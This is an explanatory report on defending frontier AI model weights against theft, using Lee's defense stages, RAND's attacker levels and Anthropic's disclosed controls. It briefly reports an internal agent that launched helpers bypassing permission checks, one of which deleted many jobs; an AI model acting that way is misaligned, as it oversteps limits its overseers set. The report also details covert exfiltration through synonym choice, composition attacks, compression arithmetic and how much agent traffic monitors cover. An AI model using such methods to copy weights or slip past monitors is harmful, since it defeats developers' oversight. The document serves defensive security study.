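# How Far AI Developers Should Go in Actively Defending Model Weights

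## The five stages of defense and the five classes of attacker

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous amount of computation, until the model can write, program or reason. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Frontier AI companies usually keep these files on servers they own or rent and sell access to the model over the internet. Customers send text and get text back without receiving the files.

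Protecting model weights is a branch of information security, and the open question is how far a private company should go. People agree on the value of well-built systems. A company could go further by having teams search for intruders, setting up decoys, gathering intelligence on the attackers and, at the extreme, running operations against the attackers' own computers. Two scales help organize the question. Robert M. Lee, who wrote a course on active defense for the SANS Institute, a training organization for security specialists, classified the work that defenders do, and RAND, an American research organization, classified the attackers.

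### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the product of data, research and, above all, computation. RAND (2024) cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its design, meaning how the weights fit together, which the stolen files themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a billion tokens, or some 750 million words, would cost about $5,000. These figures are from 2024 and the models have long since been surpassed, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

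The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A developer can filter requests and answers on its own servers, log which account asked for what, and suspend a customer or withdraw a model, but it can do none of this when a thief runs the weights elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, but someone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing. RAND judged that, with the weights in hand, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible."

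The developer also can't take the files back. Stealing weights means copying them, so the originals stay in place and the owner may not notice the theft. Changing passwords or fixing the flaw the thief used protects only the next model, because the stolen copy works without any connection to the company that made it. RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had "irreversibly leaked," and pointed to press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Those leaks became public, but a state intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

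Distillation is different from stealing weights, though people often discuss the two together. Someone who distills a model sends it a great many requests and trains another model on the answers, without obtaining the original weights. The new model has its own weights and resembles the original, more or less closely, in the areas the requests covered. The copier has to pay for the training. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 routes of attack, but the defenses against it have little in common with those against theft. Distillers send requests through the same service as customers, so a developer can limit how many requests each account makes and look for suspicious patterns among them. Even if a developer stopped all distillation, someone could still steal the weights through the network, staff, suppliers or a physical break-in.

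### Lee's five stages

*The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (Lee, 2015) arranges security work into five categories, from left to right: architecture, passive defense, active defense, intelligence and offense. The SANS Institute presents the scale as a guide to how an organization should allocate money, effort and training.

Architecture means building and maintaining systems so that there is less to attack. In *Mounting an Active Cyber Defense in the Nuclear World*, Michael Assante applied Lee's scale to nuclear plants. He included in this stage the security that engineers design into a network and their continuous checks to find and fix weaknesses. For an AI developer, the clearest example is limiting the number of places where the weights are stored. If researchers can download the weights to laptops, every laptop gives attackers a way to reach them. Developers can remove most of those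 ways in by keeping the weights on a few guarded servers and having researchers use an interface that lets them run the model but not read the files.

On top of the architecture, a company adds passive defense, meaning protections such as firewalls that work without constant human attention. One example for model weights is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a low cap can stretch the copying over days or weeks. *Active Cyber Defense*, a chapter in the collection *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, also counts encryption as passive, because encryption makes stolen data unreadable but takes no action against the download itself. The chapter puts security engineering and vulnerability assessment in the same category, whereas *Detecting the Unknown* (2019), a guide from the British Home Office, places vulnerability management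 under architecture. The difference matters little, because architecture and passive defense both come before anyone goes looking for an intruder.

With active defense, people enter. Assante describes it as analysts watching for threats inside the network, responding to them, learning from them and using what they learn to detect, block and eject the attacker. Suppose an analyst sees that an account which normally reads the weights during scheduled tests has read them on a Sunday night, from a machine it has never used. No alarm has gone off. The analyst cuts the machine off from the network, cancels the account's credentials and searches for the same pattern elsewhere. Lee later wrote about this work with a colleague, Rob T. Lee. Lee and Lee (2016), in *The Who, What, Where, When, Why and How of Effective Threat Hunting*, give it as a cycle of four phases:

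1. taking in intelligence about threats;
2. identifying the organization's assets and monitoring its network;
3. responding to incidents;
4. manipulating the threat and the environment, for instance by taking malware apart and changing the network so that it no longer works there.

Intelligence means collecting information about attackers and turning it into something defenders can use. According to the Home Office guide, defenders want to know an attacker's targets, motivations, infrastructure and capabilities, and the information has to be accurate, relevant and timely. For example, an AI developer might learn from a rival which internet addresses a hacking group used against the rival's engineers, then search its own logs for those addresses.

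Offense is action against an attacker's systems outside the defender's own network. For example, a developer might break into the server where a thief has stored the weights and delete them. Even if that worked, the developer could not know whether it had deleted the only copy.

### How the stages depend on one another

The order of Lee's categories is also advice about spending. New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015), a summary of his paper, explains that the categories on the left lay the foundation for the later ones and make them more attainable, more useful and cheaper. An organization should therefore deal with those on the left before it commits significant resources to the rest.

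An analyst can easily spot a sixth program reading the weights when two machines hold copies and only five programs may read them, but can't tell what unusual access looks like when forty machines hold copies and hundreds of programs read them. Passive defenses also help, as Assante points out, by clearing away known malware and producing the alerts and logs that analysts need. He says that architecture and passive defense together make an environment defensible, but that it isn't defended until skilled people start working in it. The Home Office similarly advised British government departments to bring their architecture, passive defenses and routine monitoring to maturity before setting up teams to hunt for hidden intruders.

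Later stages also help earlier ones. Under the Home Office guide, hunters report any new attacker behavior to the intelligence staff and turn each successful hunt into an automatic detection rule, so what they find becomes part of the passive defenses. The intelligence staff, one stage after active defense, suggest where the hunters should look.

It is harder to say how far to trust the claim about money. New America's summary gives no figures for the return, and the Home Office adopts the left-to-right order only "generally." *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, offers some support. It says that basic good practice can prevent the vast majority of malicious activity and free resources for advanced threats. But the number of attacks prevented is a poor measure for a company guarding weights, because one success by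 a capable thief matters more than thousands of failures by amateurs.

RAND recommends that organizations generally get one of its security levels working well before they invest in the next, but it adds that a company that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start early on the measures that take longest. AI developers may well be in that position, because some of the strongest protections involve rethinking how data centers are built. Lee's order is therefore best taken as a guide to where additional spending probably helps most, and a company need not finish one stage before it begins another.

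### Two meanings of "active defense"

Lee uses "active defense" narrowly, to mean defense inside the defender's own network. *Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2020), a work on the mathematical modeling of attacks and defenses, draws the same boundary. It describes active defenses as searching a network for compromises and cleaning them up, and distinguishes them from "hacking back" because they stay inside the defender's network.

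Much of the policy debate uses "active defense" more broadly. For the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, the term covers all proactive measures between passive defense and offense, including technical exchanges between defender and attacker, intelligence gathering on the internet, sanctions, indictments and trade remedies. Its examples include honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders), beacons (hidden code that reports where a stolen file has gone) and sinkholing (diverting malicious traffic to a machine the defender controls). The Center says active defense is not a synonym for hacking back, and it would forbid private companies from taking the riskiest measures.

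Other writers set the upper limit higher. In a Carnegie Endowment interview (2018), a researcher applied the term to a range of measures that included "white hat" ransomware, which would automatically encrypt stolen data on the attacker's computer. The researcher wanted to start a debate about what companies should be allowed to do, and a broad definition suited that purpose.

This ambiguity makes companies harder to judge. Two developers may each report an active defense program when one employs analysts to read its own logs and the other plants code meant to run on strangers' machines. Their legal exposure is very different. From here on, this report uses "active defense" only in Lee's sense of work inside the defender's own network, such as running a decoy server in the developer's data center. Beacons and other measures whose effects may reach outside that network belong to the gray zone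 between active defense and offense. "Hack-back" means a private victim entering or damaging an attacker's computers without authorization, and it counts as offense.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

How much defense a developer needs depends on who might attack. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, to define five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes combine funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target into a single scale, and each class can do everything the classes below it can.

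| Class | Typical operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Professional hackers working alone, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
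| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same few states, on the targets they want most |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can fall into several classes. A capable hacker group that scans the internet for easy victims is running an OC2 operation, but it may reach OC3 when it picks a target and stays with it. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The price of an attack is a poor guide to who can afford it, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than a newcomer would.

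OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because protecting against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of operation a system should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic attacks, an SL3 system criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In mid-2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

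A system that is "likely to thwart" a class of operations can still fail, and the chance that it fails at least once grows with the number of attempts. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of stopping each operation. If it faces 20 independent operations, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, since RAND did not attach percentages to its levels, but a developer that many states want to steal from should not assume that such a system makes it safe.

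RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that level's goal. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others maintained that no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

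### Why no stage equals a level

Lee's five stages classify kinds of defensive work, while RAND's five levels classify results, so a company with an active defense team has not necessarily reached SL3. Nearly every level draws on several kinds of work. The SL3 benchmark includes centralized storage of the weights (architecture), automated anomaly detection (passive defense), and manual monitoring and honeypots (active defense). Even SL1 involves a little intelligence work, since RAND expects the organization to follow security news and act on it.

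A company can also rank high on one scale and low on the other. A developer might employ excellent threat hunters and subscribe to the best threat intelligence, but let its researchers keep weights on their laptops. It would be active at Lee's third and fourth stages but fall short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

Many of the measures that RAND adds at SL5, its highest security level, belong to Lee's first stage. To get from SL4 to SL5, a developer would have to move stored weights onto a completely isolated network, buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or make them itself, and build up to eight independent layers of security. None of the measures in RAND's overview of SL5 involves acting on an attacker's computer.

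## Where AI developers stand on the spectrum today

Judging a developer requires both Lee's stages and RAND's classes of attacker. An outsider can list the protective measures in the company's latest documents and assign each one to a stage, then identify which attackers the company says it does and doesn't expect to stop.

One way to tell passive from active defense is to ask whether it still works when nobody is on duty. An egress limit does, so it is passive. Log review is active because it depends on an analyst, and if the analyst works only on weekdays, it can't stop a weekend intruder until Monday.

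### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough detail for a first attempt at placing it on the spectrum. Its Risk Reports assess the catastrophic risks from its models. The first under its current policy was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February. The second came out in August, and a security blogger went through its 186 pages in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In an appendix on weight security, Anthropic lists ten controls. In the table below, the middle column gives the usual meaning of each term, and the stages follow Lee's definitions.

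| Control at Anthropic | What it usually means | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval for weight access | A second person must agree before anyone reaches the weights | Architecture |
| Cloud storage location restrictions | Staff can keep data only in approved places | Architecture |
| Network segmentation | Barriers divide the network, so one stolen account does not open all of it | Architecture |
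| Egress bandwidth limits | Data can leave only slowly | Passive defense |
| Binary allowlisting | Only programs on an approved list can run | Passive defense |
| Hardware security keys | Logging in takes a physical device as well as a password | Passive defense |
| Device authorization | Only approved machines can connect | Passive defense |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities | Powerful accounts must prove who is using them every hour | Passive defense |
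| Network source policies | The system rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations | Passive defense |
| Centralized monitoring with anomaly detection | Software collects activity records and flags odd ones | Passive defense, or active where analysts investigate |

One could reasonably classify the hardware keys as architecture, but that wouldn't change the overall pattern that nearly every measure on the list takes effect before anyone looks for an intruder.

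The list contains no decoys, intelligence work or offense, but that doesn't prove Anthropic has none. In February, Anthropic titled the matching part of its appendix "Notable security controls," which suggests it listed only some of them, and a company that plants decoys has good reason to keep them secret. Anthropic does gather intelligence, though the cases in its September threat report (Anthropic, 2026) concern people who misuse Claude. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, which would strengthen its active defense.

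Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't identify which six. Only four controls have no redacted caveat, so at least two of the six plainly passive defenses must have one. A caveat might be trivial, such as a rollout missing a few machines, or more serious, such as a control that doesn't yet cover one of the cloud providers. Until Anthropic discloses more, each row is best read as meaning that Anthropic has some version of the control.

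Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers are not in the table, but this is not evidence about their security. If the table is extended to include them, it should leave out measures that protect something other than the weights, because companies publish many of these under the heading of security. For example, OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan for broad access to AI with strong hacking abilities, and names government agencies, financial institutions and cloud platforms among the defenders that national resilience depends on. This argument concerns the security of other organizations' networks. Anthropic has a small model paraphrase some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between tool calls, so that a rival who trains on the output learns less. This defends against distillation but does not affect a thief who runs the weights on his own computers.

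### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic groups its protections into packages called AI Safety Levels, and the package for its stronger models is ASL-3. Despite the similar name, RAND's SL3 belongs to a separate scale. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of zero-days. Such a chain combines several flaws that nobody has fixed, perhaps one to take over an engineer's laptop and another to get from the laptop to a server that holds the weights.

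Anthropic states that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that bar. This is credible about its own defenses, since the admission goes against its interests. But the claim can be little more than an informed guess about Google DeepMind or OpenAI, because rivals have no reason to show each other their networks.

In an earlier version of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. That would include many ordinary research engineers. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3, the class of attacker that an SL3 system should probably stop. Since Anthropic excludes insiders, it does not claim full SL3.

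Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity, and each addition gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder, stealing weights becomes more attractive relative to other ways of getting an unrestricted model. A developer that succeeds against distillers may therefore need to spend more on protecting its weights.

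### SL4 as a recommendation

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. For each dangerous ability that a model might acquire, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do alongside what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

The industry column calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. A model crosses the first when it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second when it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own column lists protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold. For automated research, the company plans "moonshot" projects to find unusual ways of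 resisting the best-resourced attackers, but it does not name a security level it will reach.

Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry column. Under its previous policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one careful developer stops to build defenses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In an appendix, it makes some commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

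For weight security, this argument is only half convincing. It holds when two companies have equally capable models and only one reaches SL4, because a state will steal from the other and the careful company's spending will achieve very little. But companies' models are seldom exactly equal, and thieves most want the weights of the most capable one. Good security at the company that holds those weights protects them no matter what its rivals do.

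Neither threshold is comfortably far off. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced teams make novel weapons and was far from automating research. In August it still rated both risks as low, but it attached substantial uncertainty to the weapons rating. It was also less confident than before in the research rating, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

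### The Financial Times report of December 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 4, 2026 *Financial Times* report that security assessments put both companies at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

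Anthropic's objection is fair. Assessors who can't see inside a company will miss the controls it keeps secret and may rate it too low. But they may also rate it too high by giving full credit for a published control that works badly. Anthropic's rating has support that doesn't depend on access, because the company leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope and so has not claimed full SL3. In the public accounts, OpenAI's rating rests only on the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgment.

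*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) adds that they did so as part of a bug-hunting program, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. Such a program counts in a developer's favor and belongs to architecture, since it finds weaknesses for the company to repair. Getting into part of a company's systems is also far short of copying its weights. Still, three people with a commercial AI model are much closer to OC2 than to a state, and a state could have gained the same access without reporting it.

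To reach a higher level, Rosen says, the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Nearly all of these measures are architectural, and they could make building and improving models slower. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more." She saw a mismatch between the dangers they describe and what they spend on security.

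The rating also covers only the weights, as RAND's levels do, and a thief might want other secrets. Two days before the newspaper's report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A description of such a discovery might fit in a document too short for an egress limit to slow its theft.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

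Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's Claude models in their data centers. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued on the forum that this violated Anthropic's own policy.

Habryka's argument starts from the policy's wording at the time, which said Anthropic would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. He pointed out that Claude was available in many cloud regions, so its weights had to be present in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of the three companies wanted the weights, that company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team with such access could extract the weights without much difficulty. As evidence, he cited one of Anthropic's own papers on protecting a model from whoever controls the hardware. Most of the measures it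 described were not yet standard practice.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, without exception. He would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, instead wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because the company had excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. He thought that term could naturally cover people at a partner firm who have authorized access. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

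Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then narrowed his position, explaining that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights. He wasn't sure why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". He had the impression that a partner's employees who could touch the machines but had no authorization were in scope after all, and that Anthropic was well protected against them.

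After that concession, the dispute was about engineering rather than the meaning of a word. Another participant argued that physical access to a server does not give anyone access to its contents. Amazon designed its Nitro hardware so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking its security.

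Habryka's reading of the text is the stronger one. If the exclusion covers only people with authorization, then a rival's espionage team with free access to the data center is among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. It is much less clear that Anthropic can stop them. A review of Amazon's design is real evidence, but it covers only one of the three hosts, and the difficulty of a physical attack remained in dispute. The danger may be small. Habryka put the chance that any of the three hosts would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent, and a critic thought even that was far too high, since an attempt would be a felony and could ruin the company. Habryka's complaint was that a security promise should have a definite meaning, and he didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless.

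In August 2026 Anthropic still listed corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. Under its newer policy, Anthropic also asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe and relies less on fixed lists of attackers. Karnofsky had said during the exchange that so much specific detail was probably a mistake. A less specific policy is easier to keep up to date, but it gives outsiders fewer statements to check.

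### What outsiders cannot check

A control that a developer has described publicly may not be running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its filters for dangerous biology requests to any traffic from its human-feedback vendors, whose workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. When Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections in February 2026 and rated the risk they address as "very low but not negligible," it had not yet noticed the problem. The filters have nothing to do with weight theft, but a company that was wrong about one of its main safeguards for eleven months could also be wrong about an entry in the table above.

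Even a control that is running may cover only part of the network. Anthropic gives no public figure for how much of its network its "centralized monitoring" covers, but it does give figures for monitoring its own AI agents. One monitor covers all the extended reasoning from the most common agent setups. Another checks 25 percent of the impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest.

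Two incidents from the August report show what can get past monitoring. In the first, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. In the second, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to models they were not supposed to use. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then, the contractors had been able to access one of its most capable models for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. A careful thief might be harder to detect, because they would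 delete nothing and there may be no one to send a tip.

All of this is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. A developer that describes its failures looks worse than one that keeps silent, even when its security is better, so a competitor's silence deserves no credit in a comparison. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away from the August document with a somewhat better view of the company, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. Outsiders cannot test that assumption from the public text.

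Some of a developer's secrecy is justified, because a precise account of its security gaps would help thieves, but it can still give a few outsiders access. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review its Risk Reports. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a regulatory framework that would require developers to show how they had reduced catastrophic risks and to answer to a government agency with the authority to act. An inspector from such an agency could read the six redacted caveats without making them public.

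## Architecture and passive defense: making theft slow

Most of Anthropic's published controls are architecture or passive defense. Some reduce the number of people, programs and machines that can reach the weights. Others slow copying enough that someone has time to notice an intruder who gets through anyway. Slowing copying works because weights are unusually large, and a tenth of them is of very little use to a thief.

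### Fewer copies and two-person approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six routes of attack. Five lead toward the weights: employees' devices, suppliers' software, physical break-ins, cloud services, and limited accounts that an intruder can upgrade. The sixth is exfiltration. Deleting a copy of the weights closes several of these routes at once. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) argued more generally that complexity gives attackers more to attack, so a developer that wants the highest security has to simplify radically. She said some researchers still had weights on their own machines. Commercial use limits how many copies a developer can delete, though, since every data center that serves customers needs one.

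At Anthropic, an employee who needs to reach the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and have a colleague approve temporary access. A thief who stole an engineer's password would still need the key and a colleague's approval.

Requiring a colleague to approve an engineer's access to the weights can fail. A colleague who sees twenty requests a week may start approving them without reading them, and malware on the engineer's laptop can wait for a genuine approval and then use the open session. The requirement also applies only to people, and the servers that run the model read the weights all day without approval, so an intruder who takes over one of them doesn't need approval either.

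### Signed code

Any program that can load the weights can probably copy them, so the developer also has to control which programs run. With signed code, reviewers approve a program, and a secret key produces a signature from its exact contents. The machine checks the signature before running the program, and the signature won't match if anyone has changed even one character of the program.

Anthropic requires signatures and extra reviews for changes to its most sensitive code, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. It claims only that its list of approved programs for staff computers, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware."

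A signature proves who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe. Reviewers may approve a program with a bug or a library that an attacker has tampered with, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign any code.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem called a composition attack. Suppose one approved operation reads a block of weights to check it for errors, another copies data into a diagnostic log, and a third sends logs to a different machine. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who can run them in that order can steal weights. To prevent this, firmware, the software built into the chip, could accept operations only in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into one large program and verify the whole. Current products lack such protection,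 and it is uncertain whether either method would work for training and research, where the code changes constantly.

### Weights that stay encrypted outside the chip

Encrypting the stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In an ordinary server, the main processor, called the host, handles the decrypted weights and passes them to the accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the calculation. Anyone who controls the host can read the weights as they pass through it.

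Confidential computing is meant to keep the host out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how it could protect both customers' data and the model itself. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want for the highest security level, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge.
2. When the accelerator starts, it records which firmware it is running and signs that record.
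3. The system that holds the weights checks the record before it sends them, in encrypted form.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. It encrypts the results again before it lets the host back in.

Traffic between accelerators is encrypted too, since a large model runs on many chips at once.

The weights still have to exist in plain form inside the accelerator while it computes, so an attacker with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip could try to extract them. Makers of commercial chips don't promise to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and they want the accelerator to enforce it alone. Ascend-CC, a design from 2024, doesn't require trusting the host's processor, but it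 is a research design that developers can't buy for a data center.

These features also take years to arrive, because chip designers have to include them before the design goes to the factory. An AI company that asks for them once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation.

### Egress limits

A good enough intruder can get past every defense described so far. An egress limit is useful because it is designed for that case. Engineers work out how much data needs to leave the machines that hold the weights and cap the flow a little above that.

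When Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, it called them "preliminary" and singled them out as the control most specific to protecting weights. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish before someone noticed. Setting the limits also had an immediate benefit, because staff had to find out where data was flowing, which helped them detect and respond to unusual traffic.

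An intruder with administrator access may be able to raise a cap that exists only in software. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap. A link that physically can't exceed a certain rate stays slow no matter who controls the computers at either end.

The harder problem is that a cap on outbound data must leave room for legitimate traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a theft from a company with 100 million daily users, who each receive about ten pages of text, for a total of about 3 terabytes a day. The weights in its example take up 3.6 terabytes, so if a thief could use the full allowance, a cap just large enough for the customers would let all the weights out in little more than a day.

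A thief can't use all of the company's outgoing traffic if the company inspects it and blocks anything that doesn't look like a normal answer. The thief then has to open customer accounts, have the compromised server send them answers, and hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for example through the choice between two synonyms. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control at most 0.2 percent of the accounts without attracting attention and could use about a tenth of the data in each answer. Under these assumptions, the thief could extract up to about 600 megabytes of the weights a day.

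### The arithmetic of a slow theft

Brown and colleagues reduce the thief's problem to two formulas. The number of days needed is the compressed size of the weights divided by the amount the thief can smuggle out each day:

days = compressed size / daily covert outflow

If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft on each day, the thief succeeds only by escaping detection on every one of them:

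chance of success = (1 − p)^days

The table shows how long a thief who can get out 10 gigabytes a day would need to steal a 2-terabyte model, with and without sixteenfold compression.

| Size to smuggle out | Days needed | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, uncompressed | 200 | about 13% | almost nil |
| 125 GB, compressed 16 times | 12.5 | about 88% | about 27% |

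Compression makes a theft that would probably have failed likely to succeed. Even a defender with a very good chance of catching an intruder, 10 percent a day, would lose the model about one time in four.

The kind of product a company sells matters as much. Under the paper's assumptions, a thief hiding data in text would need 6,000 days to steal a 3.6-terabyte model, or 188 days after compressing the weights 32 times. If the average user also receives one image a day, those times fall to 118 days and less than 4 days. Adding half an hour of speech cuts the time for the compressed weights to under five hours, and adding half an hour of video cuts it to about seven minutes. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the ones that send finished pictures, sound and video to customers, so that the language model needs only a low-bandwidth connection.

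A developer can also use the formulas in reverse to set a bandwidth cap. Suppose it wants the thief's chance of success to be no more than 1 percent. At p = 1%, the theft must take at least 458 days, so the covert outflow for the 125 gigabytes must stay below about 270 megabytes a day. At p = 10%, the theft must take at least 44 days, and the limit rises to nearly 3 gigabytes a day. If threat hunters make detection ten times as likely, the developer can therefore allow about ten times as much bandwidth.

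These results overstate the defender's chances because a constant p treats each day as a fresh chance to catch the thief. In practice, a monitoring system that misses something one day will often miss it the next. Suppose half of all thieves use a channel nobody watches, where p is zero, and the other half face a p of 2%. The average is still 1%, but over 200 days the thieves succeed about 51% of the time, compared with 13% under a constant p. Lowering the cap so that the theft takes 400 days should cut their chances to 2% according to the formula, but in this example they stay at about 50%. A lower cap gives the company more time to detect a theft, but that time helps much less if the company is monitoring the wrong channels.

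Brown and colleagues mention some simplifications that favor the thief. Their p stays the same however much the thief does, although a busier intruder should be easier to spot. Compressing the weights on the victim's servers also uses computing power, which someone might notice, though the thief could make this less conspicuous by compressing a small piece at a time. They also assume a thief who is already on the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but who has no physical access and so can't bypass the network by carrying out a storage drive.

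### How small can a stolen model get?

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work immediately and run fast, whereas a thief can wait to unpack and repair it. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so they only had to store the list and each match's position in it. They then compressed the remaining errors the same way. After unpacking the weights, they briefly trained the model to repair the damage from compression.

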